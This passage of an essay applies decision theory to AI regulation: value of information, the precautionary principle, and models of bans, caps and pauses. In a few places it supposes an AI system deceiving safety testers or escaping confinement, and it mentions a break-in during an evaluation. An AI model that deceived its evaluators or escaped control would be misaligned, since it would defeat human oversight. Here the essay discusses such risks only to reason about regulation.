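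*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) shows that free information can look harmful to someone who uses a range of probabilities. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Between them there are ten black and ten white marbles, but nobody knows how they are divided. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The probability of black is exactly 50%, so the bet is worth 1. But after learning which urn the coin selected, a person can say only that the probability is between 0 and 100%. The bet might then be worth as little as −1, so a person who follows gamma-maximin rejects it, whichever urn it is. If they foresee this, they would pay almost 1 to avoid learning which urn was selected.

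The same thing can happen with a safety test. Suppose everyone agrees p is 10%, and that an AI system has an even chance of passing a new honesty test. Experts cannot agree on what a pass would mean, because the system might be safe or might be good at deceiving its testers. After a pass, the probability of the catastrophic state could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. The range is the same after a failure, because the two probabilities must average 10%. For example, if the probability is 2% after a pass, it is 18% after a failure.

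| | Range for p | Gamma-maximin's choice | Expected value, judged before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% exactly | Licence | 14 |
| System passes | 0–20% | Ban | 0 |
| System fails | 0–20% | Ban | 0 |

At 20%, Licence is worth −32, so gamma-maximin selects Ban after either result. The legislator can foresee this and prefers a licence worth 14 to a test that will lead to a ban worth 0, so they would give up almost 14 units of value to stop the test.

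This matters because a ban on building superintelligence may also restrict research on whether it is safe, which was one of Ball's complaints. Gamma-maximin could support prohibiting a harmless safety study just because its results would be hard to interpret. If the study went ahead anyway, a supporter of licensing would switch to supporting prohibition whatever the result. I take this to be a defect of the rule, since a test is no reason for a ban if it leads to one whether the system passes or fails.

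Good's theorem applies only when obtaining information leaves the options and their payoffs unchanged. Research into better training algorithms, which Scher and colleagues want to restrict, doesn't meet this condition if it speeds the development of dangerous systems. The case for restricting it should therefore rest on that danger, and making that case doesn't require gamma-maximin.

Maximality does better, though not perfectly. After the honesty test, it would permit all three options, so it permits both running the test and refusing it. Bradley and Steele prove more generally that maximality may permit people to avoid free information but never requires it. Good's theorem implies that each member of the imaginary committee would gain, or at least not lose, by learning the result and then following their own judgement. Maximality always permits the option that each member would then choose.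 So no member can be sure that learning would turn out worse, and the whole committee never agrees that avoiding the information is better. The same is true of E-admissibility.

### Higher stakes, wider ranges

All these rules take the range as given, but how wide it should be is often unclear. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, proposes that the width should depend on the stakes, with higher-stakes decisions relying only on probability judgements held with more confidence. In Hill's example, a governor accepts an estimate of at most 1 in 100,000 when deciding about a factory, but is not sure enough of such an estimate to use it for genetically modified crops, where the consequences could be much worse.

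In Hill's model, a person has several sets of probabilities, each inside the next. The smallest contains the estimates the person would use for minor decisions, and the largest excludes only what they are very confident is wrong. A function that Hill calls the cautiousness coefficient assigns one of the sets to each decision according to its stakes. He compares this to a scientific community, where some purposes require only that all the leading scientists accept a claim, while others require that every scientist accepts it.

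Suppose a legislator's inner range for p is 2–10% and the next range out is 1–30%. Two capabilities have the payoffs in the original table, but each unit is a thousand times larger for the second. The expected-value rule gives the same result for both, because multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change which option is best. With Hill's proposal and gamma-maximin, the legislator could license the first capability using the inner range but ban the second using the outer range. This is a better argument for treating superintelligence differently from AI-assisted fraud than simply asserting that one calls for more caution.

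The approach also divides the work sensibly, since experts can supply the nested ranges and elected politicians can decide how much confidence a decision needs. Hill's *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (2025) illustrates this with climate science. The UN climate panel's best estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause 3°C of warming. The panel has high confidence that the figure is likely to be between 2.5°C and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. Surveys about AI catastrophe show the spread of opinion, but they don't include a similar confidence grade for each range.

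The effect of widening the range still depends on the decision rule. Under gamma-maximin, a wider range can only make a ban more likely in the two-state table, because the upper bound rises or stays the same. Under maximality or E-admissibility, a wider range never removes an option from the permitted list and often adds one. Under these rules, Hill's maxim would leave legislators with the least guidance on the decisions that matter most, so anyone who uses it to argue that a ban is required also has to defend a cautious rule such as gamma-maximin.

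## Testing an absolute prohibition for consistency

Under gamma-maximin and the other rules for ranges of probability, a large enough benefit can still outweigh some risk of catastrophe. Some supporters of a ban hold instead that no benefit could justify any increase in the risk of extinction, however small. Philosophers disagree about whether giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe is consistent with other principles of rational choice.

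### Absolute priority and a very large cost

Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out an exact version of the rule, which the philosophers Bartha, DesRoches and Steel defend. Given options A and B, it says to choose B if either

- B has a lower probability of catastrophe, or
- the probabilities of catastrophe are the same and B has the higher expected value in other respects.

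Philosophers call this lexical priority because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

Suppose a government can approve one of two AI systems for discovering medicines. System A has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe and would do little good. System B has a two-in-a-million chance and would lead to a cure for every cancer. If avoiding catastrophe has absolute priority, the government must choose A, even if B would also cure every other disease.

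If the catastrophe is instead treated as a very large but finite loss, B's extra one-in-a-million risk counts for a millionth of that loss, and a large enough benefit can always outweigh it.

| Cost of the catastrophe | Extra benefit at which B becomes the better choice |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 0.001 |
| 1 billion | About 1,000 |
| 1 trillion | About 1 million |
| Absolute priority | None is enough |

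Giving absolute priority to avoiding a harm also differs from assigning that harm infinite disutility. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) describes a doctor who can cure a fatal disease with any of three drugs. The chance of a fatal reaction is 20% with the first, 1% with the second and one in 100 million with the third. If death has infinite disutility, all three drugs have infinite expected disutility, and the doctor has no reason to prefer the third. A doctor who gives absolute priority to avoiding death compares the probabilities of a fatal reaction directly and chooses the third drug.

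An absolute prohibition still has trouble with tiny risks. Smith points out that many people would drive to a pharmacy to fetch painkillers for a friend's headache, although they know the trip could end in a fatal accident. Supporters of a ban can reply that they give priority only to preventing extinction, but they still have to reject system B.

Giving absolute priority to avoiding extinction doesn't always favour a ban, because a ban can also end in extinction. Let p be the probability that freely permitted AI would cause extinction, and r the probability of another extinction threat that only the AI could avert. Suppose licensing leaves 40% of the first risk and, because of delays, 30% of the second. The chance of extinction is p if the AI is allowed, 0.4p + 0.3r if it is licensed, and r if it is banned. A ban has the lowest chance only if r is below about 57% of p. If p is 10%, r must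 be below about 5.7%. If p is one in a billion, the rule still favours a ban if r is below about 0.57 in a billion, however much good the AI would otherwise do.

### Peterson's two results

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), the philosopher Martin Peterson gives two proofs that precaution, stated precisely, conflicts with other conditions on rational choice. He calls outcomes "fatal" if they are worse than some threshold, which he leaves open.

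His strictest formulation is close to absolute priority. If one option is more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, choose the other, and if they are equally likely to have one, rank them equally. Peterson proved that this conflicts with three conditions taken together:

- **Dominance:** an option that does at least as well in every state, and better in one, is better.
- **Total order:** anyone can rank any two options, and the rankings are consistent.
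- **Covariance:** other things being equal, the less likely a bad outcome is, the better.

The second proof uses a milder formulation, in which an option is worse if it is more likely to have a fatal outcome, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough. Peterson also replaces covariance with a condition he calls Archimedes. If a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly compensate.

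*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) illustrates this with four equally likely outcomes, worth 10, 5, −5 and −10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from 10 to 5 lowers the average by 0.5, and moving ten points from −10 to −5 raises it by the same amount. Boyer-Kassem notes that "incoherent" is a slightly misleading word for Peterson's results, because the principle contradicts other conditions that Peterson considers more important, rather than itself.

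In *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, Peterson (2007) says he would give up precaution rather than one of the other conditions because he thinks they are fundamental to rationality, while precaution amounts to "pure pessimism". His example is a London drug trial in which six healthy volunteers became critically ill in March 2006. Researchers cannot foresee every such reaction without testing drugs on people, so a rule against proceeding without sufficient knowledge would stop most clinical trials.

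Peterson would keep precaution as a guide to belief. Mistaking a safe new substance for a dangerous one is seldom disastrous, but the opposite mistake may be. A legislator could follow this advice by favouring the higher estimates of p and then using an ordinary decision rule.

### When likelihoods and values cannot be compared

Boyer-Kassem accepts that Peterson's proofs are valid but objects to their assumptions, which require comparing the likelihoods of outcomes. This is possible only if someone can list those outcomes. Many writers think precaution matters most when nobody can, as when refrigerants unexpectedly damaged the ozone layer.

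The Archimedes condition also assumes that people can weigh fatal outcomes against ordinary ones. Boyer-Kassem replies that precaution starts from the idea that some outcomes are so bad that no benefit can make up for them. More generally, he doubts that it is fair to balance an economic gain in one place against deaths in another.

He also argues that the milder formulation misrepresents precaution because it considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In his example, a team has to repair a leaking nuclear plant. To add numbers, suppose plan Y kills the team if one device explodes, which has a 20% chance of happening. Plan X kills the team if any of five other devices explodes, each with an 8% chance. An analyst using the formulation compares 20% with 8% and selects plan X, although X has a 40% chance of killing the team. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary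 Principle*, answers that an analyst should merge states with the same outcome and apply the formulation only where each option has one possible fatal outcome. If a more general principle implies the formulation in those simple cases, any problem with the formulation there is also a problem for the general principle.

In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) argued that he could answer every objection. Boyer-Kassem then conceded that people could rank likelihoods if they had more information, but still doubted that anyone could extend the proofs to values that cannot be compared.

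In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) does extend them. He allows for pairs of events that nobody can rank by likelihood. He assumes only a rule that picks one or more acceptable options from any list, not a ranking of the options. An option can be acceptable without being at least as good as the others. For example, someone torn between patriotism and pacifism might find both enlisting and refusing acceptable without thinking them equally good.

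### Two catastrophes of different size

Stewart's first theorem is that the strict formulation and covariance are inconsistent with each other, even without dominance or total order. To see how the proof works, suppose a dangerous AI system might be stolen or might escape, but not both, and theft is more likely. A government has one emergency team, which can prepare for only one of these events. If the event it has prepared for happens, a tenth of humanity dies, but if the other happens, everyone dies.

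| Plan | Neither happens | Theft (more likely) | Escape (less likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for theft | No deaths | A tenth of humanity dies | Everyone dies |
| Prepare for escape | No deaths | Everyone dies | A tenth of humanity dies |

Both plans lead to catastrophe in the same states, so catastrophe is equally likely under each, and both are acceptable under the strict formulation. But the plans differ only in which catastrophe is paired with the more likely event, and preparing for theft makes extinction the less likely catastrophe. By covariance, preparing for theft is then the only acceptable plan, which contradicts the earlier result that preparing for escape is also acceptable.

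Deep uncertainty and incomparable values don't prevent the contradiction. The probability of theft could be anywhere from one in a million to 40%, as long as it is higher than the probability of escape. People need to agree that extinction is worse than the loss of a tenth of humanity, but they don't have to weigh deaths against money. Only someone who could never say that one event was more likely than another would avoid the contradiction.

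The proof depends on the clause that treats equally likely catastrophes alike. Stewart acknowledges that a defender of precaution may drop it. If the government may break ties by counting deaths, it will prepare for theft, as covariance requires. Dropping the clause removes the conflict in general, because exchanging a worse outcome for a better one in the more likely state can never raise the total chance of catastrophe. The rule that Bartha, DesRoches and Steel defend has no such clause, so the first theorem doesn't refute it.

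A related problem remains when the probabilities differ slightly. A rule that gives all catastrophes the same priority would require accepting a 1% chance of extinction to avoid a 1.001% chance of losing a tenth of humanity. Its defender could give extinction absolute priority over other catastrophes, but would then have to accept the near-certain death of a tenth of humanity to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion.

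### One exception is enough

Stewart's second theorem uses the milder formulation, which has no clause about ties. It replaces Archimedes with the much weaker assumption that at least one trade-off is acceptable. This means that, for at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, the option with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe is still acceptable. In that pair, only one outcome is catastrophic and none is negligibly unlikely.

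For example, suppose a policy can lead to a catastrophe, to life as it is now or to a cure for every cancer:

| Option | Catastrophe | Life as it is now | Cure for every cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Y | 2% | 1% | 97% |

If doubling the risk counts as a sufficient difference, the milder formulation forbids Y and every other trade of this kind. Anyone who would accept even one such trade therefore cannot consistently hold that formulation.

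Stewart's assumption meets an objection from Steel, who had argued that nobody can say, without being arbitrary, what increase in risk would exactly offset a given benefit. The assumption doesn't require an exact offset, or even that X and Y can be compared. But it doesn't show that someone who refuses every such trade is making a mistake. *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) argues that such a person is "just being inconsistent with something she does not adhere to". On this view, Peterson's proof identifies where precaution departs from cost–benefit analysis, and whether to accept trade-offs is a question about values. Boyer-Kassem is right about the logic, but Stewart's theorem makes his position harder to hold because it requires him to refuse every trade of this kind.

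Stefánsson observes that most people who know of the warnings about existential risk from AI still support AI research, because it promises safer roads and better medical diagnoses. Anyone who gives absolute priority to avoiding existential risk has to say that these people are all wrong, or that the research adds only a negligible risk.

### Small steps and separate approvals

Most defenders of precaution don't want to be absolutists, so they allow exceptions for small risks or for small differences in risk. Stefánsson proves that either exception causes a new conflict if some trade-offs are acceptable.

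Suppose a legislature prefers the safer of two AI systems unless their risks differ by less than one percentage point, in which case it prefers the one with larger benefits. Three generations of a system have risks of catastrophe of 1%, 1.6% and 2.2%, and each brings much larger benefits than the last. The legislature prefers the second generation to the first and the third to the second. But the third is 1.2 points riskier than the first, so it must prefer the first to the third, which makes its preferences circular. If it votes on each generation as it arrives, it can reach a level of risk that it would have refused in one step.

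A fixed limit on risk avoids the circle but can lead to conflicting decisions. Suppose the legislature permits anything with a risk of at most 1%, and three capabilities each have an independent risk of 0.5%. It can approve each one separately, but together they have a risk of about 1.5%, so it must reject the set. This conflict arises even if the capabilities don't interact harmfully. Stefánsson's example is farm chemicals. To avoid the conflict, a regulator would have to judge, all at once, every chemical that farmers might ever ask to use. A monthly ceiling on total risk would be easier to administer, but whether a firm got its licence might then depend on who had applied first.

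Stefánsson doesn't claim that these results refute the precautionary principle. The results assume that people can compare at least some likelihoods, so they don't apply to complete ignorance. A defender may also reject one of the conditions rather than the principle. Rejecting the second condition, that approving every part should lead to approving the whole, seems less objectionable than accepting circular preferences. Many ordinary safety rules already violate that condition, as when a lift can carry any one of twenty people but not all of them together.

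### Trade-offs first, caution second

Stewart suggests that the conflict may come from applying trade-offs and caution at the same time, and he explores applying them one after the other. As in Levi's approach, he first uses E-admissibility to remove every option that is not best in expectation under at least one credible probability distribution, then chooses among the rest with a cautious rule, gamma-maximin. Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, first reducing the chance of catastrophe and then considering benefits.

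Stewart's order can exclude a safe compromise. Suppose legislators are sure that either AI will cause a catastrophe or a pandemic will arrive that only AI could stop, but they have no idea which. The licence in this table works badly in both cases.

| Option | AI catastrophe | Pandemic | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | −1000 | 100 | −1000 |
| Licence | −550 | −500 | −550 |
| Ban | 0 | −1000 | −1000 |

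Whatever the odds, at least one of Allow and Ban has an expected value of −476 or higher, while the licence is never worth more than −500. E-admissibility therefore rules out the licence, which leaves gamma-maximin with a tie between two options that could each lose 1000. Many people would prefer the licence because it limits the loss to 550. Stewart recognises the general worry that a vast gain in security may be worth some sacrifice in expected value, but says he knows of no precise and coherent version of that view.

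### A ban with a probability threshold

A legislature might therefore prefer a ban that applies only above a certain risk. Suppose it bans any capability with more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing catastrophe and weighs costs and benefits in the usual way below that level. Neither of Stewart's theorems applies to this policy. It doesn't require equal treatment of equally likely catastrophes, and it allows trade-offs below the threshold. It also avoids circular preferences, but it still has the problem of separate approvals.

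The threshold creates an arbitrary jump. If it is set at 1 in 10,000, a large enough benefit can justify raising a capability's risk from zero to 0.99 in 10,000, but no benefit can justify raising it further to 1.01 in 10,000. The second increase is about a fiftieth the size of the first, yet the policy gives it infinitely more weight. Any other threshold would create the same jump at a different point. Smith proposes that the risks people may ignore should depend on how abnormal the outcome would be, instead of how improbable. That would hardly settle disputes about superintelligence, since people who expect it to escape human control don't consider that outcome abnormal.

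Deep uncertainty makes the threshold of 1 in 10,000 harder to apply. The expert medians of 2–10% are far above it, but the superforecasters' range of about 0–1% includes it. A single high estimate can trigger the ban if the law uses the top of the range, and a single low estimate can prevent it if the law uses the bottom.

The ban also needs a threshold for how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Stefánsson imagines a government that is about to decide against a lockdown during an epidemic because its experts agree that the number of patients in intensive care will stay just below the level it considers catastrophic. An adviser whom nobody trusts then predicts one more patient, which would reach that level. Because the adviser might be right, giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe now requires the lockdown, whatever it costs the economy.

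Making the harm threshold vague doesn't make the prohibition consistent. If one extra patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, economic gains can justify adding patients one at a time until the result is plainly catastrophic, and the government's choices form a cycle. Stefánsson argues that the alternative is paralysis, where the government is permitted neither to impose a lockdown nor to avoid one.

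The harm threshold is less arbitrary for extinction, because humanity either survives or does not. Stefánsson grants that it may make sense to treat this as a difference in kind. A ban on AI that helps build biological weapons has no such natural boundary. Anyone who defines a catastrophe as a million deaths has to explain why the millionth death matters so much more than the one before it. A ban aimed only at extinction still has the jump in probability.

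How serious these jumps are depends on the threshold's purpose. A speed limit sets a threshold because officials need a rule they can enforce, and any such rule needs a cut-off. Nobody thinks that driving slightly above the limit is far worse than driving slightly below it. Bartha, DesRoches and Steel defend absolute priority partly on similar practical grounds, as an approximation that may work better than calculations based on unknown probabilities. Stefánsson accepts that they may be right.

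These results count only against the claim that no benefit could ever justify the risk, so they don't count against a ban that a legislature adopts because expected value or gamma-maximin favours it. Legislators who defend a threshold of 1 in 10,000 as a convenient rule have given up that claim, so they should be willing to reconsider the threshold if a capability just above it offers enormous benefits.

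## Choosing between a ban, a licence, a cap and a pause, and saying when it ends

Legislators who treat a threshold as a convenient rule expect to revise it, so they face a series of decisions, whereas the payoff table represents a single permanent choice. A legislature can ban a capability this year and permit it in five years, but it cannot reverse a permission that has led to extinction. It can also leave a later decision open with a pause, which is a ban meant to end, or a cap, which lets development continue up to some limit.

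Suppose a temporary ban lasts long enough for researchers to discover which state is true. The legislature then allows the capability if it is harmless and keeps the ban if it is catastrophic. This option adds a fourth row to the table, which assumes that the delay uses up a fifth of the benefit.

| Option | Harmless state | Catastrophic state | Expected value at p = 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
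| Allow | 100 | −1000 | −10 | 1000 |
| Licence | 60 | −400 | 14 | 400 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Temporary ban, then decide | 80 | 0 | 72 | 20 |

The temporary ban weakly dominates the permanent one and is worth about five times as much as the licence. That advantage over the licence depends on the evidence arriving, and a ban that also stops the relevant research may keep it from ever arriving, which would make the ban permanent in practice. If the chance of decisive evidence is q, and the ban otherwise stays in force, its expected value is 72q, which beats the licence's 14 only if q is above about 19%.

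Tests can also be wrong. If they clear a catastrophic capability 5% of the time, the temporary ban's expected value falls only from 72 to 67, but its worst payoff falls to −1000. Maximin therefore favours the permanent ban, and would even if the tests made this mistake once in a billion times. Anyone who follows maximin strictly can never lift a ban on the basis of fallible evidence, so sponsors who call a ban temporary need some other rule for ending it.

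### Waiting while the evidence comes in

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch, sector by sector, from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might find it impossible to withdraw chatbots even after discovering that pupils learned less with them. A planner should let a sector adopt the technology when

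extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if the disaster strikes.

Here μ is the probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The loss includes future damage and lost output. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so sectors switch gradually, starting with those that could do the least damage.

In the main example, μ starts at 20%. A disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, and because a short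 wait loses little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future.

The formula also implies that no sector should adopt the technology for roughly the first 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one, partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old. A planner who maximises expected value would therefore forbid all use for a decade or two, without appealing to worst cases.

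Companies that bear only part of the damage from AI adopt it too early, and sometimes in the wrong sectors first. For instance, AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can correct the order of adoption, which the same tax on every sector cannot do. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, in their model, some ban of this kind is better than leaving companies unregulated.

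All this assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast no matter how much they use the technology. Gans (2024) examines what happens if they learn mainly by using it. Faster adoption then reveals harms sooner, and the case for faster adoption is stronger if it can be reversed.

Each assumption fits some capabilities. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model gives accurate instructions for making a pathogen, so a ban on releasing such models need not stop them from learning about the risk. The effects of an AI tutor on children appear only when children use it. Superintelligence is harder to classify. Nobody can learn from years without a catastrophe whether a forbidden system would have caused one, and Ball may be right that researchers would have to build much of it to find out. But the harm could also be irreversible, which weakens the argument for learning by use.

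### A limit that moves with the evidence

Developers usually know more about their systems than regulators do. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask what a regulator can guarantee despite knowing less. In their model, a company pushes a technology to higher levels and cannot go back. Higher levels are better if the technology is beneficial and worse if it is harmful. Both sides learn as development proceeds, but the company learns more and is more willing to take risks. The regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid each further step. It wants the rule that gives the best result in the worst case, given that it doesn't know what the company will learn or how much risk the company will accept.

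The best rule lets the company develop without penalty up to a limit and forbids anything beyond it. The regulator sets the limit at the level where it would stop if it ran the project itself using only its own evidence, and raises or lowers it as that evidence changes.

The proof first shows that no rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator would get by running the project directly, because the company may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. It then shows that the hard limit does at least as well when the company does know more. If the company stops early, the more cautious regulator would also have stopped on seeing the company's evidence. If the company reaches the limit, the outcome is the one the regulator would have chosen.

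The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose the company will continue while it puts the chance of harm below 10%, but the regulator would continue only below 5%. If a run of uneventful tests brings the company's estimate down to 9%, it carries on, although the regulator would stop after seeing the same results. This is more likely when disasters are rare and sudden, because each quiet month makes developers a little more hopeful. Without a hard limit, the regulator's worst case worsens without bound as the technology's reach grows, provided the possible harm grows faster than the possible benefit. A tax cannot prevent this, because a sufficiently eager company will pay it.

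This is a good argument for a hard limit but not for a permanent ban. The worst case concerns what the company knows and how much risk it likes. The regulator still has its own probability that the technology is harmful, and sets the limit by expected value. A very pessimistic regulator would set it at zero, which amounts to a ban, but a legislator who cannot assign that probability cannot get a limit from the theorem. A limit of zero would also never rise, because in this model evidence comes only from development. Koh and Sanguanmoo warn against reading their results as support for every quantity limit, since regulators can make limits too strict or too lax. One of their real examples is drug testing, where a company may test a drug on more people in each phase if the earlier results are good enough.

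The model also suggests that when a company at the limit announces that it is now confident, the regulator should move the limit only for evidence it can inspect itself, because it cannot tell weak optimism from well-founded optimism.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline

People who propose pacing AI tend to promise that the danger will stay low and the delay short. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when a regulator can keep both promises. A risk ceiling limits the danger of catastrophe in any month. A deadline limits how late any stage of development may arrive, so that a rival cannot take the lead. Whether the two conflict depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan counts a promise as guaranteed only if it holds for every value of this quantity that the regulator cannot rule out.

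The scenario takes its main figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top experts at almost all mental tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Computing power doubles every six months, and a company normally uses 50% of it to make models more capable, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. The ceiling allows a risk of about 5% a month in total, or 1.6% for each of three companies. No stage may arrive more than 12 months late.

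The danger at any moment is

(danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Without any such knowledge, the danger of running the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. Gan fits a central value for the productivity of safety research to the AI Futures Project's estimates. At that value, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task about 17. The company has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 of permitted delay. If productivity is below 17.2/30 of the central value, or 57%, no rule can keep both promises.

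Gan then constructs a policy that works if productivity is at least 69%. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and makes no progress on capability. Computing power quadruples in that time, so the company can then follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. At 69% productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the central scenario. Customers receive nothing until month 30 and lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

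| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out (central value = 100%) | Can it keep both promises? | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No | – |
| 57% to just under 69% | Unknown | – |
| 69% | Yes, with 12 months of safety research first | 13% |
| 100% | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 4.1% |

The cheaper policy in the last row also leaves a risk of 8% if productivity is exactly at the central value. Better evidence about safety research would therefore be valuable even if it did not change anyone's estimate of p, because ruling out the lower productivity values cuts the cost to customers by about two-thirds. A regulator who cannot rule out arbitrarily low productivity cannot guarantee this ceiling with any deadline. Supporters of a long ban would give up the deadline, while people who fear a rival more would relax the ceiling.

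Slowing development can increase risk. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power and reserves 25% for safety. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models operate for longer before the final one is reached.

The figures of 8% and 13% follow from the scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan assumes that companies obey, that assessors can measure monthly risk, that the danger ends when the final stage arrives, and that lessons from early models fully protect later ones. If half of those lessons went out of date, the policy would need productivity above the central value. With the ceiling alone, companies could comply every month for 30 months and still run a 77% chance of catastrophe.

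### Pausing late and briefly

Gan's policy does its waiting at the start, whereas Bostrom, who counts only the interests of people now alive, favours a short pause near the end. In his simplest model with safety progress, p₀ is the risk of launching superintelligence now, r is the rate at which research reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait is

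(1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

or no time at all if this is negative. He sets the death rates at 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400. With an initial risk of 10%, people should launch immediately if research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, but wait about 19 months if it halves the risk each year. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, they should wait a little over nine years.

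Bostrom prefers a late pause because he also assumes that safety research works best soon after the dangerous system exists. Researchers can then probe the real system in confinement and use its abilities to help them, instead of having to study weaker systems. He expects some weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, and diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to pause for months or a few years once the system is ready but before wide release. In some of them, it is also best to speed up development beforehand to reach the productive period sooner.

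He also models safety tests. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing each test, and the people in charge launch or wait depending on the results. This works better than fixing a launch date in advance, because very dangerous systems keep failing. However, the tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk, which would justify a licence on the original payoffs, from a 20% risk, which would justify a ban.

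Gan compares early and late pauses. If early research is as productive as later research and its lessons last, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to start is just after month 9 of the 18. Even then, waiting only lowers the remaining risk from 30% to 27%.

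A late pause also requires people to keep a finished superintelligence confined while they study it. Anyone who expects it to escape would want the pause to start before it is built, and the Hugging Face break-in, which began during an evaluation, is some evidence for their view.

Bostrom thinks that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards might be dangerously abrupt. A pause might also never end, because each generation of people in charge may be neither very old nor very ill, and so could have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its own lead by pausing, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But with leads of only a few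 months, such a pause would be too short for anyone who expects safety research to take years.

### Building the capacity to decide later

Governments could also prepare for several policies before choosing one. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. Its measures include confidential reporting by developers, protection for whistleblowers, public testing bodies, better security against theft, and hiring more experts than governments currently need. Some rules could be "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated trigger occurs. Because such institutions take years to build, governments would have to start before knowing whether they will need them.

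Winter and Bullock oppose strict precaution. They doubt that a ban in democracies would reduce the danger if authoritarian states carried on, and they are not convinced that AI's risks are any more "infinite" than its benefits. They prefer the rough heuristic that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run. This is weak evidence about extinction, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to observe it.

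Their case for spending resembles some arguments for a ban. They say even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify a measure's cost many times over. But they apply this reasoning only to public money, and they remain wary of anything that would slow innovation.

The proposal works only if warning comes in time. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months, and few legislatures could pass a major law that quickly. If-then rules help because the legislature passes the law in advance. A supporter of a ban could accept the whole programme and add a trigger that prohibits further development as soon as tests find a specified ability. Such a trigger would activate MIRI's off switch automatically. The remaining dispute would be over how low to set the trigger and what developers may do before anyone reaches it.

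### The dispute over cryptography research

In late 2026 American officials and AI companies faced this kind of choice over AI's ability to find weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics involved. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

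The request came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. The agency wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

Accounts of the companies' response differ. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the two companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks, but they announced no pause. The next day Reuters reported that both companies and Google had paused work, Anthropic since October (Faisal 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). Both accounts may be true, since a company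 can stop new work and also restrict access to existing results.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she called for careful disclosure, but argued that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

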